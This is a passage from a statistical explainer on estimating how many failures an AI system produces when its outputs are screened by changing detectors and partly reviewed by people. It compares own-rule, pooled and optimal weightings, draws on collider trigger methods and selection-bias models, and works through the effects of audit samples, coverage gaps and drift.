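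Cell D supplies 81% of the remaining variance because reviewers find only about two failures there on average. They have a 14% chance of finding none, in which case the estimate averages 1,800. Reweighting cannot help, because both rules review cell D at the same 1% rate. Reviewing more unflagged outputs would help. At a 2% rate, the standard deviation would fall to 121, compared with 167 with own-rule weights. Moving reviews from flagged to unflagged outputs does not work, at least in this example. Halving the review rate for flagged outputs would free enough reviews to raise the rate for unflagged ones to 1.25%, and the standard deviation would be 159.

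### Why pooled weights never do worse than own-rule weights

Suppose the rules were fixed before the data came in and the traffic is the same in every period. Consider failures of one kind, $x$. Rule $k$ sends on average $N_k p(x)\pi_k(x)$ of them to reviewers. Own-rule weights count each one $1/\pi_k(x)$ times, so together the batches contribute a variance of $p(x)\sum_k N_k/\pi_k(x)$. Pooled weights count each one $N/\sum_k N_k\pi_k(x)$ times, which gives $p(x)N^2/\sum_k N_k\pi_k(x)$. The pooled figure is never larger, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

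$$\Big(\sum_k N_k\Big)^2 = \Big(\sum_k \sqrt{N_k\pi_k}\,\sqrt{N_k/\pi_k}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_k N_k\pi_k\Big)\Big(\sum_k \frac{N_k}{\pi_k}\Big).$$

The two sides are equal only if every rule gives $x$ the same inclusion probability, which is why cells A and D gain nothing.

That argument treats the counts as Poisson. The exact variance is slightly smaller, by $\sum_k N_k m_k^2$, where $m_k$ is the average contribution to the estimate from one output screened under rule $k$. With own-rule weights, every $m_k$ equals the failure rate $\mu$, so the reduction is $N\mu^2$. With pooled weights, the $m_k$ differ, but $\sum_k N_k m_k$ is still $N\mu$, so the reduction is at least $N\mu^2$ by Cauchy–Schwarz. Since pooled weights give a smaller Poisson variance and at least as large a reduction, their exact variance is also smaller. Agarwal and colleagues proved the result for logging policies by the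 same two steps. In their experiments, the gain was largest when the two policies differed most.

Pooled weights do not always beat deleting a bad batch. In the toy example of Agarwal and colleagues, pooled weights cut the variance from 64.27 to 12.43, but discarding the response from the badly matched policy cuts it to 4.27. The variance is a main term minus a second term, and adding the bad response to the good one reduces the second term (from 67.2 to 45.8) more than the main term (from 71.5 to 58.2).

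When failures are rare, the subtracted term is negligible. In the two-batch example it is about 2, against a variance of 24,753. An extra batch can only add to the sum $\sum_k N_k\pi_k(x)$ in the main term, so it cannot make the estimated rate noisier. When reviewers read only 0.3% of unflagged outputs in period 1, own-rule weights did better without that period. With pooled weights the team can keep both periods, and the standard deviation is 189 instead of 294. An extra batch can still introduce bias if the traffic has changed.

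Agarwal and colleagues could not find a general ranking between pooled weights and inverse-variance weighting. In their tests, inverse-variance weighting did better when the policies were far apart, and pooled weights did better when they were closer. In the two-batch example, pooled weights are clearly better (157 against 226), because inverse-variance weighting gives each batch a single weight, even though period 1 is informative about cell B and nearly useless for cell C.

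### How much better another estimator could be

Veach also proved a bound on how far the balance heuristic can fall short of the best possible weighting functions. For any other unbiased choice,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat F_{\text{balance}}) \le \mathrm{Var}(\hat F_{\text{other}}) + \Big(\frac{1}{\min_k n_k} - \frac{1}{\sum_k n_k}\Big)\mu^2,$$

where $\mu$ here is the quantity to be estimated. The balance heuristic already minimises the integral in the variance formula, so a rival can gain only through the subtracted sum, which lies between $\mu^2/\sum_k n_k$ and $\mu^2/\min_k n_k$. If the two-batch team had fixed its 14,900 reviews per period in advance, the extra term would be $(1/14{,}900 - 1/29{,}800)\times 2{,}000^2$, or about 134. Taking that off the variance would move the standard deviation from 157.3 to 156.9.

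*Optimal Multiple Importance Sampling* (Kondapaneni, Vévoda and colleagues, 2019) pointed out a gap in the proof. The upper limit on the subtracted sum assumes that weights are never negative, but an unbiased estimator can have negative weights. In one of the paper's examples, the balance heuristic has a variance of 1.33. The bound implies that no other weighting can get below about 0.8, but the paper's optimal weights reach 0.31.

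Veach also argued that, with $m$ methods, dividing a fixed number of samples equally among them gives at most $m$ times the variance of any other split, plus a small term, so the division matters little. In *Multiple importance sampling revisited*, Sbert, Havran and Szirmay-Kalos (2018) showed that his proof fails when the weights depend on the sample counts, as the balance heuristic's weights do. They also objected to calling the additional term small, because although it shrinks as samples accumulate, so do the variances on either side of the inequality. They did not say that the inequality is false, and they proved a matching one for samples whose method is picked at random each time. Their improved estimator relies on Veach's first bound, so that result still holds for non-negative weights.

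A team that has some choice in how to split its reviewing budget should therefore work out the effect of different splits, as above for flagged and unflagged outputs. *Generalizing the Balance Heuristic Estimator in Multiple Importance Sampling* (Sbert and Elvira, 2019) loosens the formula further by letting the coefficients in the denominator differ from the actual shares of samples. With the best choice of coefficients, the result is never worse than the balance heuristic. However, the new formula has an extra factor that depends on the batch, so the batch labels are needed again.

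The optimal weights of Kondapaneni and colleagues are easier to understand as a correction to the balance heuristic. The correction uses a control variate, which here is a mixture of the sampling densities, $g(x) = \sum_k \alpha_k p_k(x)$. Its integral is $\sum_k\alpha_k$, because each density integrates to one. The program applies the balance heuristic to $f - g$ and adds the known integral back. The closer $g$ is to $f$, the less there is left to estimate by sampling. The best $\alpha_k$ solve a set of linear equations, one for each sampling method. Unlike a simple pooled count of failures, this estimate also uses samples with $f(x) = 0$, so the team must keep the reviewed outputs that turned out to be harmless, along with their inclusion probabilities.

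Kallus and colleagues use a predictive model as the control variate. Let $\hat q(x)$ be a model's estimate of the probability that output $x$ is a failure. Applied to a screened stream, their estimator is

$$\hat T = \sum_{\text{all } i} \hat q(x_i) + \sum_{\text{reviewed } i} \frac{N}{\sum_k N_k\pi_k(x_i)}\,\big(y_i - \hat q(x_i)\big).$$

The model predicts the total over all the traffic, and the reviewed outputs correct the prediction. A bad model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it, provided that the team knows the inclusion probabilities and fits the model on different items from the ones it is correcting. Kallus and colleagues proved that if the model converges to the true probabilities $q(x)$, no other estimator can have a lower variance in large samples, apart from some irregular ones that their theory excludes. For the number of failures, that minimum is

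$$N\left\{E\!\left[\frac{q(x)\,(1-q(x))}{\bar\pi(x)}\right] + \mathrm{Var}\big(q(x)\big)\right\}, \qquad \bar\pi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k N_k\pi_k(x).$$

The minimum depends on the inclusion probabilities only through their average. Kallus and colleagues found it surprising that letting the weights depend on each item's source does not lower this minimum. This is good news for a team without batch labels, since even the best estimator would not use them.

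Huh and Seo do without a predictive model. They derive a closed form for the best weights in a class that includes own-rule, pooled and inverse-variance weighting. It starts from the pooled estimate and adds a control variate made from the $K$ logging policies. In the notation for logged decisions, $r$ is the payoff, $\pi_e$ is the new policy's probability of the logged action, and $\pi_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of the old policies' probabilities. Each logged item contributes

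$$\frac{r\,\pi_e}{\pi_{\text{avg}}} + \sum_k \alpha_k - \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\pi_k}{\pi_{\text{avg}}}.$$

The terms with $\alpha$ average to zero over the pooled data, so they reduce noise without shifting the estimate. The coefficients solve $T\alpha = c$, which is a pair of equations in two unknowns when there are two policies. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the average of $\pi_j/\pi_{\text{avg}}$ over the data from policy $i$, and $c_i$ is the average of $r\pi_e/\pi_{\text{avg}}$ over the same data.

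The gains in Huh and Seo's experiments are large. On a set of handwritten digits, with ten times as much data from the badly matched policy as from the well-matched one, the standard deviation was 0.037 with own-rule weights, 0.025 with pooled weights, 0.015 with inverse-variance weighting and 0.007 with the new weights. It was 0.020 with Kallus and colleagues' estimator. With known logging probabilities, the new estimator had a lower error than the three older weightings in all 276 comparisons. With estimated probabilities, it had a lower error in 262 of 276. A version that includes a predictive model outperformed Kallus and colleagues' estimator in all 92 configurations with known probabilities and in 66 of 92 with estimated ones. Huh and Seo's optimality proof covers large samples and known probabilities, and they did not analyse how stable the estimated weights are in small samples.

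None of this would help the two-batch team much. If the four cells are all that a model can tell apart, the minimum of Kallus and colleagues corresponds to a standard deviation of 156.6, and simple pooled weights already give 157.3. The factor $1-q(x)$ explains why so little is left to gain. In cell A, where 15% of outputs are failures, knowing that rate exactly removes 15% of the cell's main variance term. In cell D the rate is about 0.01%, and knowing it removes almost nothing. Even a model that traced all the cell-D failures to a tenth of the cell would predict a rate of only 0.1% there. Huh and Seo's experiments measured how often a trained classifier was right, which is a common event, so a control variate could remove much more of the variance. For rare failures, a better model is more useful for deciding which outputs to review than for reducing variance.

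### Trigger weights at particle colliders

Physicists at particle colliders pool data in much the same way. A collider produces far more collisions than anyone can store, so a fast test called a trigger selects which events to record, for example by checking whether the energy in part of the detector exceeds a threshold. If a trigger fires too often, the system keeps only one in $d$ of its events. The operators hold the settings constant within a run and may change $d$ between runs. *Combining Triggers in HEP Data Analysis* (Lendermann, Haller and colleagues, 2009) explains how to correct for this selection.

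With one trigger, an event from run $k$ can get the weight $d_k/\varepsilon_k(x)$, where $\varepsilon_k(x)$ is the probability that the trigger fires on such an event. This is an own-rule weight. Lendermann and colleagues recommend an average over runs instead:

$$w(x) = \frac{\sum_k L_k}{\sum_k L_k\,\varepsilon_k(x)/d_k}.$$

Here $L_k$ is the luminosity of the run, which measures how many collisions it delivered. Replacing $L_k$ with $N_k$ and $\varepsilon_k/d_k$ with $\pi_k$ gives the pooled weight. The paper's argument for this weight is that if a fixed number of weights must add up to a fixed total, the sum of their squares, and with it the statistical error, is smallest when they are all equal. In the paper's simulation of 20 runs, half the runs kept between a fifth and all of their events, and the other half kept about one in a hundred. Both kinds of weight recovered the original distribution,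 but the averaged weights gave a much smoother curve.

An event can also fire several triggers, each with its own $d_i$. If the system decides independently for each trigger whether to keep the event, the probability that at least one of them keeps it is

$$P(x) = 1 - \prod_i\left(1 - \frac{r_i(x)}{d_i}\right),$$

where $r_i(x)$ is 1 if trigger $i$ fires and 0 if it doesn't. The same formula covers an AI output that can reach reviewers by more than one route. Suppose that reviewers read half of the flagged outputs and, independently, a fifth of the outputs that users report. An output that is both flagged and reported has an inclusion probability of $1 - 0.5\times 0.8 = 0.6$. The alternative is to count each event through only one of its triggers and ignore the others. Using all $m$ triggers can shrink the error by a factor of up to $\sqrt m$, although Lendermann and colleagues expect a rather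 small gain in many practical cases.

Triggers are not always independent. Two nearly identical triggers that each keep every hundredth event may count in step and keep the same ones. Triggers that share a component miss the same events when that component fails to respond. For two triggers, the overlap term can be corrected by replacing the second trigger's firing probability with its probability given that the first has fired. Language-model judges can have the same problem. If two judges descend from the same base model, they may well give borderline scores to the same outputs, and multiplying their separate flag probabilities then gives the wrong overlap.

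According to Lendermann and colleagues, the averaging assumes that an event that fired a trigger in one run would have fired it in any other. If somebody redefines a trigger, for example by moving its threshold, the analyst must split the data into groups with constant definitions and compute the weights within each group. Lendermann and colleagues therefore advise against frequent redefinitions. In one of their methods, however, the average can include data from before and after a redefinition if the analyst has modelled each trigger's firing probability as a function of properties measured afterwards. The analyst can then use the model to calculate the probability under every definition.

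A failure dataset can usually qualify for that exception. The team has the text of each reviewed output, so it can score that text with every saved detector version and apply every old threshold to the scores. If a judge's answers vary between runs, the team can run it repeatedly to estimate the flag probability. Agarwal and colleagues call the corresponding assumption about logging policies very mild, since a company can store the code of its own policies. The assumption is less mild for a team that rents its detector from another company and cannot get the old version back. That team has to split its data as the physicists do, and ends up with own-rule weights across the split.

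Real trigger histories can be messy. *A Novel in situ Trigger Combination Method* (Buzatu, Warburton and colleagues, 2012) combined three triggers in a search for the Higgs boson at the Fermilab collider, using several years of data. One trigger went through four versions. Another applied three thresholds in succession, and its operators raised two and lowered the third, so each version could accept events that the other would reject. That trigger also had a bug early on, and the analysts treated it as switched off for the affected 1.7% of the data. The third trigger was introduced after about a quarter of the data had been collected.

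Buzatu and colleagues discard some events to keep the calculation manageable. For each event, they work out which trigger was most likely to select it, and they keep the event only if that trigger actually selected it. They therefore don't need to know how the triggers overlap, and the method scales easily to many triggers. A team that cannot work out how its review routes depend on each other could do the same.

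### Old traffic rescanned by a new detector

Teams that keep their logs often run a new detector over old traffic. Every output from period 1 then has two chances of review. If the draws are independent, the inclusion probability is

$$\pi(x) = 1 - \big(1-\pi_1(x)\big)\big(1-\pi_2(x)\big),$$

which is the trigger formula with two routes. The result is the same if the team skips outputs that it has already reviewed, because $\pi_1 + (1-\pi_1)\pi_2$ is the same number.

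Suppose in the two-batch example the team runs version 2 on the traffic of period 1 and reviews a random half of the outputs it flags, without drawing another sample of unflagged outputs. The inclusion probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in cell A and from 0.01 to 0.505 in cell C, and stays at 0.5 in cell B and 0.01 in cell D. About 1,030 of the 5,000 outputs drawn already have labels, so the rescan requires about 3,970 new reviews. The standard deviation of the period-1 estimate drops from 177 to 107. Applying version 2's whole rule, including the 1% sample of unflagged outputs, would require about 13,700 new reviews and lower the standard deviation to 80.

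The advantage of a rescan over pooling two periods is that both rules apply to the same outputs, so the estimate for period 1 does not depend on whether the traffic in period 2 was similar. To pool the periods as well, the team uses the combined probability for period 1 and puts $N_1\big[1-(1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_2)\big] + N_2\pi_2$ in the denominator of the pooled weight.

Two bookkeeping errors are easy to make here, and both are easiest to see when version 2's whole rule is applied to period 1. The first is to treat the rescan as another batch and use $\pi_1 + \pi_2$ in the denominator, which works only if an output drawn twice appears twice in the table. Most databases remove duplicates, and the period-1 estimate would then average about 850 failures instead of 1,000, with nearly all of the shortfall in cell A. The second is to assume that the draws are independent when they may not be. Some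 systems decide whether to review an output by converting its identifier to a fixed number between 0 and 1 and comparing that number with the sampling rate. If the rescan uses the same numbers, it picks the same half of cell A again, so the true inclusion probability there is 0.5, and dividing by 0.75 would give 400 failures in that cell instead of 600.

### The premises of pooled weighting

Pooled weights ask for more than own-rule weights do. The derivation and the proof above rest on four premises:

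1. The batches come from the same population, and a failure means the same thing in each of them. Otherwise there is no single $p(x)$ to cancel and no single $y(x)$ to average. Own-rule weights need only the labels to be consistent.

2. The team can compute every rule's inclusion probability for every reviewed item, including items that it reviewed before or after that rule was in force. It also knows how much traffic each rule screened, at least in proportion.

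3. Every kind of failure has a non-zero inclusion probability under at least one rule. This is weaker than what own-rule weights require, which is a non-zero probability under each rule. If reviewers in the two-batch example had read only flagged outputs, pooled weights would have given 1,800 of the 2,000 failures, against 1,500 with own-rule weights.

4. Nobody chose the rules by looking at the labels that the weights will later multiply. A version 2 trained on the labels from period 1 breaks this premise, because the pooled weight of a period-1 item contains version 2's inclusion probability, which now depends partly on that item's own label.

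## What the versions cover together and where they overlap

In the two-batch example, the 1% sample of unflagged outputs has so far given every failure some chance of review. It is also the first thing a busy team would cut, because it accounts for 19,800 of the 29,800 reviews but finds only about five failures.

### The two-batch example with flagged outputs only

Suppose the team cuts it, so reviewers read half of the flagged outputs and nothing else. The table shows which cells account for the shortfalls given earlier.

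| Cell | True failures, both periods | Failures found | Own-rule estimate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| B | 200 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| C | 400 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| D | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2,000 | 750 | 1,500 | 1,800 |

With own-rule weights, every failure counts as two. Nobody could have found a cell-B failure in period 2 or a cell-C failure in period 1, so half of each cell's total is missing. With pooled weights, a cell-B failure counts as four, because its inclusion probability averages 0.25 over the two periods. The cell-B failures found in period 1 then also represent those that nobody could find in period 2.

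No weights can recover the 200 failures in cell D, because Veach's two conditions require both weights there to be zero and to add up to one.

A reader cannot detect this from the confidence interval. Dropping the unflagged sample reduces the pooled estimate's standard deviation from 157 to about 69, so the estimate looks more than twice as precise. But its 95% interval, roughly 1,660 to 1,940, excludes the true total of 2,000.

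### How threshold changes and retraining affect coverage

If a team changes only the threshold, the lowest threshold it used determines what the pool covers. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 adds the outputs that score between the two, but raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 adds nothing because the pool already includes them. The pool covers the same outputs in either order, but the order determines which period has no data of its own on the outputs between the thresholds. The pooled estimate fills that gap with data from the other period.

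Retraining can add coverage even when the number of flags stays the same. In the example, version 1 covers 1,400 of the 2,000 failures and version 2 covers 1,600. Together they cover 1,800, although the outputs flagged by either version make up only 1.6% of the traffic.

If a language-model judge's answers vary between runs, almost any output has some chance of being flagged, so coverage is complete in theory. Suppose the judge flags a conversation in 1% of runs. The September rule in the Ash audit requires at least one flag in four runs, and it selects this conversation about 4% of the time. The December rule requires at least three flags in four runs and selects it about four times in a million, which gives an own-rule weight of about 250,000. With equal traffic in the two months, the pooled weight would be about 51, because the September rule accounts for nearly all of the conversation's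 chance of selection.

A non-zero selection probability is too weak a requirement in practice. *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (Laforgue and Clémençon, 2019) studies how to train a classifier on several samples drawn under different rules. Its guarantees require that, for every item, at least one rule gives a selection probability above some fixed positive number.

### Audit samples and defensive mixtures

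An audit sample provides such a floor. If reviewers read a random 1% of all outputs regardless of what the detector does, every output has an inclusion probability of at least 1%, and no weight exceeds 100. Agarwal and colleagues similarly recommend keeping every action's probability above a small number when deploying a logging policy. Pinterest also limits the weights by giving every post a minimum chance of selection.

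In simulation work, the technique goes by the name of defensive mixture sampling. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing a share $\lambda$ of the samples from the target distribution $f$ itself, and the rest from a distribution $g_0$ that concentrates on the rare events of interest:

$$g(x) = \lambda f(x) + (1-\lambda)\,g_0(x), \qquad \frac{f(x)}{g(x)} \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

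The weight $f/g$ cannot exceed $1/\lambda$, even if $g_0$ is a poor choice, so the variance is at most about $1/\lambda$ times that of a simple random sample of the same size.

The two-batch example with its unflagged sample has this form. Each period's 14,900 reviews include a random 1% of all outputs, counting 100 of the 5,000 flagged reviews as part of that 1%, so $\lambda$ is 10,000/14,900, or 0.67. Simple random sampling would give a standard deviation of 366. Hesterberg's bound multiplies the variance by 1.49, so the standard deviation would be at most 447 even if the detector's flags were worthless. It is actually 157 because the flags are useful.

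Hesterberg generally set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.5, and advised a larger value when $g_0$ matches the events of interest poorly. Failure data may also need a larger value. If the two-batch team reviewed every flagged output and used its remaining 4,900 reviews per period on unflagged ones, $\lambda$ would fall to about a third and the standard deviation would rise to 207, because the extra flagged reviews would add precision where the estimate was already precise.

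Hesterberg's own application was a model of the oil stocks an electricity company needs for the winter. A shortage occurred in about 0.3% of simulated winters, so the best design drew half its samples from ordinary winters and half from winters tilted towards a shortage. It estimated the expected cost of shortages about 200 times as efficiently as plain simulation. Without the ordinary half, the standard estimator would have done about 3,000 times worse than plain simulation on quantities that do not depend on shortages, such as average stocks. Hesterberg also pointed out that the observed weights may not reveal the problem, because the simulation may never draw a sample from the neglected region. Likewise, the 750 failures found among flagged outputs do not reveal cell D.

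A mixture can contain several designs. Owen and Zhou showed in 2000 that using the component distributions as control variates keeps the variance within a known ratio of what the best single component would have given, even though nobody knows which component that is. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) starts from this result and finds that drawing equally from every component gives the best worst-case guarantee but is too conservative when there are many components. If a pool of batches includes an audit sample as one of its components, Owen and Zhou's result limits how much worse the combined estimate can be than the audit alone.

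A very small audit sample formally restores coverage but doesn't improve the estimate much. If reviewers read 0.1% of unflagged outputs instead of 1%, the estimate is still unbiased, but they have an 82% chance of finding no failures in cell D. The estimated total is then near 1,800, about what it would be with no audit. Each failure they do find adds 1,000 to the estimated total. The audit is more useful here for limiting how many failures there could be. If reviewers find no failures in a random share $a$ of some group of outputs, the 95% upper bound on the number of failures in that group is about $3/a$. This bound is 300 failures at 1% and 3,000 at 0.1%, while with no audit it is the number of outputs in the group.

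The team could use pooled weights even if it audited only one batch. Reviewing 2% of unflagged outputs in period 1 and none in period 2 leaves the weight in cell D at 100. But the period-2 data could then account for only 800 of that period's 1,000 failures, and the team would have to assume that cells B and D had not changed since period 1. Auditing a sample from every batch gives each period its own estimate.

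### Batches with no record of how much traffic was screened

A team may have kept its reviewed items and every detector version but deleted its traffic logs. It then knows the inclusion probabilities $\pi_k(x)$ and the number of reviewed items $n_k$ in each batch, but not the volumes $N_k$ needed to compute pooled weights. Since $n_k$ is on average $N_k Z_k$, the team could estimate the volumes if it knew the overall review rates $Z_k$, but those are also unknown.

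Vardi (1985), in *Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models*, solved the general form of this problem, in which several samples come from one unknown distribution and each sampling rule favours some items over others in a known way. Vardi showed when the samples can be combined to estimate the distribution, and reduced the calculation for $K$ samples to $K-1$ equations in $K-1$ unknowns.

Kong, McCullagh and colleagues (2003), in *A theory of statistical models for Monte Carlo integration*, derived the same estimator for simulations. In the notation for failure data, the equations are

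$$\hat Z_r = \sum_i \frac{\pi_r(x_i)}{\sum_k (n_k/\hat Z_k)\,\pi_k(x_i)}, \qquad r = 1,\dots,K,$$

where the outer sum runs over all reviewed items from all batches. One over the denominator is the familiar pooled weight, with $n_k/\hat Z_k$ in place of $N_k$. It estimates how much of the traffic item $i$ represents. Multiplying by $\pi_r(x_i)$ and adding up gives the share of this reweighted traffic that rule $r$ would send to reviewers. The equations require that share to equal the $\hat Z_r$ that went into the weights.

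Doubling every $\hat Z_k$ doubles both sides of the equations, so they determine only the ratios between the $\hat Z_k$. The analyst fixes the scale by making the weights add up to one. The team also does not need to know what share of flags its reviewers read, provided that the share was constant within each batch, because an unknown constant in $\pi_r$ goes into $\hat Z_r$ and cancels in the weights.

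A simple way to solve the equations starts with a table that has one row for each reviewed item, one column for each rule, and entries $n_r\pi_r(x_i)$. The program rescales each row to sum to 1, then each column to sum to $n_r$, and repeats until both hold. Each final entry is the estimated probability that an item of that kind in the pool came from that column's batch.

Kong and colleagues noted that shuffling the batch labels leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the method requires only the number of items from each batch, not which items came from which batch. Tan showed in *On a Likelihood Approach for Monte Carlo Integration* that no method based on estimating equations has a lower large-sample variance. With a single sample, the method reduces to the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Combining surveys with different known sampling probabilities is very close to the problem here. Kong and colleagues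 expected to find the general version used for that purpose, but did not find it in the two survey-sampling papers they cite.

### Recovering the shares from a shared cell

This example uses the flagged-only data again, but without traffic logs. Batch 1 holds 2,000 items from cell A and 3,000 from cell B. Batch 2 holds 2,000 from cell A and 3,000 from cell C. Simple pooling would give cells A, B and C shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

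Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the shares of the covered outputs that versions 1 and 2 flag. In batch 1, cell A makes up 2,000 of 5,000 items, so its share of the covered outputs must be $0.4V_1$. By the same reasoning, batch 2 puts it at $0.4V_2$. Both expressions describe the same cell, and with two batches the system of equations comes down to setting them equal:

$$\frac{2{,}000}{5{,}000}\,V_1 = \frac{2{,}000}{5{,}000}\,V_2.$$

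So $V_1 = V_2 = V$, and cells B and C each have a share of $0.6V$. The three shares add up to $1.6V$, which must equal 1, so $V$ is 0.625. Cells A, B and C then have shares of 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, which match their actual counts of 4,000, 6,000 and 6,000 outputs per period. The failure rate among covered outputs is 5.6%, while simple pooling gives 7.5%.

The method is more useful when the volumes differ. If period 2 had three times as much traffic, batch 2 would hold 6,000 items from cell A and 9,000 from cell C. Simple pooling would give shares of 0.40, 0.15 and 0.45, but the equations would still give 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Because reviewers read half of the flags in both periods, the counts in cell A also show that three times as many outputs were screened in period 2.

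This inference holds only if the mix of outputs stayed the same. If total traffic had stayed level and outputs of kinds A and C had become three times as common, the reviewed data would look identical.

### The overlap condition

Now suppose that cell A is empty, so that batch 1 holds 3,000 items from cell B and batch 2 holds 3,000 from cell C. The equation for $V_1$ becomes

$$V_1 = 3{,}000 \times \frac{V_1}{3{,}000},$$

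which is true for any $V_1$. Cell B could make up 1% of the covered outputs or 99%. The team still knows that 1.7% of cell B and 3.3% of cell C are failures, but the combined rate could lie anywhere between those two figures.

The link can also break when the versions agree on many outputs. To save effort, a team might tell reviewers in period 2 to skip anything version 1 would have flagged. Batch 2 then contains only cell C, and no item in either batch could have appeared in the other.

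Vardi found a simple graphical test for whether the equations have a unique solution. The graph has a point for each batch, and an arrow from batch $k$ to batch $l$ if rule $k$ could have selected at least one of the items in batch $l$. The solution is unique exactly when every batch can be reached from every other by following arrows. A team can run the test on its data by scoring every reviewed item with every saved version. Gill, Vardi and Wellner (1988), in *Large Sample Theory of Empirical Distributions in Biased Sampling Models*, proved that the samples identify the underlying distribution when the corresponding graph for the population is connected. In that graph, a line joins two batches if their rules can both select some part of the population.

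Versions 1 and 3 need no flags in common if version 2 overlaps with both. *Large sample theory of empirical distributions in biased sampling models* notes that if the graph of overlaps splits into separate groups of batches, the method still works within each group. It cannot estimate how large the groups are relative to one another.

Threshold changes on a single version never break the link, because one flagged set always contains the other. Retraining and new filters can break it, or leave too little overlap for the link to be useful. *Fighting Selection Bias in Statistical Learning* (2021), which applies the method to training image classifiers, requires sufficient overlap, exactly known rules and joint coverage. Laforgue and Clémençon consider the overlap sufficient to link two samples only if the product of their selection functions, averaged over the population, exceeds a fixed minimum.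 For detectors that review everything they flag, this product is the share of traffic that both versions flag.

In the worked case, the estimated ratio of cell B to cell C has a relative standard error of

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2{,}000}+\tfrac{1}{2{,}000}+\tfrac{1}{3{,}000}+\tfrac{1}{3{,}000}} \approx 4\%.$$

If each batch held only 20 items from cell A, with cells B and C as before, the error would be about 32%. Reviewing more of cells B and C would barely reduce it.

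### From the covered outputs to all traffic

Even with plenty of overlap, the shares apply only to the covered outputs. The reviewed items would look the same whether cell D contained 984,000 outputs per period or none, so they cannot be used to estimate the fraction of traffic that the detectors cover. Gill and Wellner make this point about any sample from a restricted part of a population. The 5.6% failure rate is correct for outputs that at least one version would flag, but it is 56 times the rate for all traffic.

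Outside records can supply part of what is missing. If the team still knows that reviewers read half of the flags, the pooled estimate is 1,800 failures. If a billing record also shows 2,000,000 outputs, the estimated failure rate is 0.09%. This rate assumes that cell D contains no failures, so it is a lower limit, apart from sampling error. Economists face a similar gap when they sample people separately according to the choice they made, because the samples never overlap. Gill and Wellner describe how Charles Manski and Steven Lerman handled this in 1977 by assuming they already knew the overall share of people making each choice.

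The other remedy is to add a random sample of the whole population, which overlaps with every batch and so links them all. Gill and Wellner showed that when the other samples come from non-overlapping groups, the estimated size of each group is exactly as precise as it would be from the random sample alone, however much data the team has from within the groups.

If a single detector flags 1% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 outputs contains about 100 that it would flag, so the estimated flagged share has a relative standard error of about 10%. Reviewing twice as many flagged outputs would not reduce this error. The detector can score the random sample without human review, and scoring 100,000 random outputs would reduce the error to about 3%.

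If the team recorded its sampling rates, it can also use the audit sample in place of the lost traffic log to estimate the total number of outputs. In each period of the original example, reviewers read 9,900 unflagged outputs, sampled at a rate of 1%, and 5,000 flagged ones, sampled at 50%. Dividing each count by its rate gives 990,000 and 10,000, which add up to the period's 1,000,000 outputs. This estimate of the total has a standard error of about 1%.

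## Whether the batches come from the same population

With pooled weights, the cell-C failures found in period 2 also represent those that reviewers mostly missed in period 1. This is safe only if cell-C outputs were as common, and failed as often, in both periods. The users, the AI system and the reviewers' guidelines can all change between batches, so a team should expect some drift and work out how much harm it does.

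### The two-batch example with drift

Suppose that cell C has 400 failures in period 2 instead of 200, still among 6,000 outputs, and that nothing else changes.

| Cell | True failures, period 1 | True failures, period 2 | Own-rule estimate, both periods | Pooled estimate, both periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| C | 200 | 400 | 600 | 792 |
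| D | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,200 | 2,200 | 2,392 |

Reviewers find about 2 cell-C failures in period 1 and 200 in period 2. Multiplying these 202 failures by the pooled weight of 3.92 gives an estimated total of 792. This in effect applies period 2's failure rate to both periods.

The pooled estimate still has the smaller standard deviation, 162 against 231, but it is now too high by 192 on average. The root mean square error combines the two:

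$$\sqrt{192^2 + 162^2} \approx 251.$$

Own-rule weights have no bias, so their error is their standard deviation, 231. The drift more than cancels the gain in precision. The pooled estimate's 95% interval contains the true total only about 78% of the time.

The two methods break even when cell C has about 370 failures in period 2, a rise of 86%. Pooled weights are better for smaller changes. With ten times the traffic at the same review rates, the break-even rise would be only about 28%, because the bias grows in proportion to the traffic and the standard deviation only with its square root. Kish (1999), in *Cumulating/Combining population surveys*, similarly notes that biases matter more as more surveys go into an average, because the variance shrinks.

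For outputs of one kind, with equal traffic in the two periods, the bias of the pooled estimate is

$$\frac{\pi_2-\pi_1}{\pi_1+\pi_2}\,(F_2-F_1),$$

where $F_k$ is the number of failures of that kind in period $k$. The fraction is 0 in cells A and D, 0.96 in cell C and −0.96 in cell B. Failures in cell A could double without biasing the total at all. In the cells where the versions disagree, almost the whole change turns into bias.

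### Changes in the traffic

Cell C could also reach 400 failures because it doubled in size, to 12,000 outputs, while its failure rate stayed at 3.3%. If the team went on assuming equal volumes, the pooled estimate would again average 2,392. This time the team can correct it. Running both saved versions over the logs shows how many outputs fell into each cell in each period, and no one has to read them. With $N_k(x)$ for the number of outputs of kind $x$ in period $k$, the pooled weight becomes

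$$w(x) = \frac{\sum_k N_k(x)}{\sum_k N_k(x)\,\pi_k(x)}.$$

The weight for cell C is 18,000/6,060, or 2.97, so its 202 failures become 600 after weighting. The standard deviation is about 158, so the correction loses almost no precision.

Four cells may be too coarse for this. Suppose cell C contains both medical and programming questions, and answers to the medical ones fail more often. If users start asking more medical questions, the cell's failure rate rises although its size stays the same. Counting by topic within the cell would fix that, provided the team sorts topics the same way in both periods. Dobi and colleagues report that in many of Pinterest's policy areas, changes in topic mix and labelling quality move the daily figures more than sampling error does.

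Counting outputs cannot show whether the failure rate changed among outputs that look alike. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, using a simulated stream of inputs and four prediction rules to choose from. They grouped the inputs by what the rules predicted. Halfway through, they swapped the frequencies of the two most common true labels within each group, leaving the predictions and group sizes unchanged. A selector that relied on all its past labels kept choosing the old rule. Its accuracy was 23%, compared with 72% in a stream without the swap.

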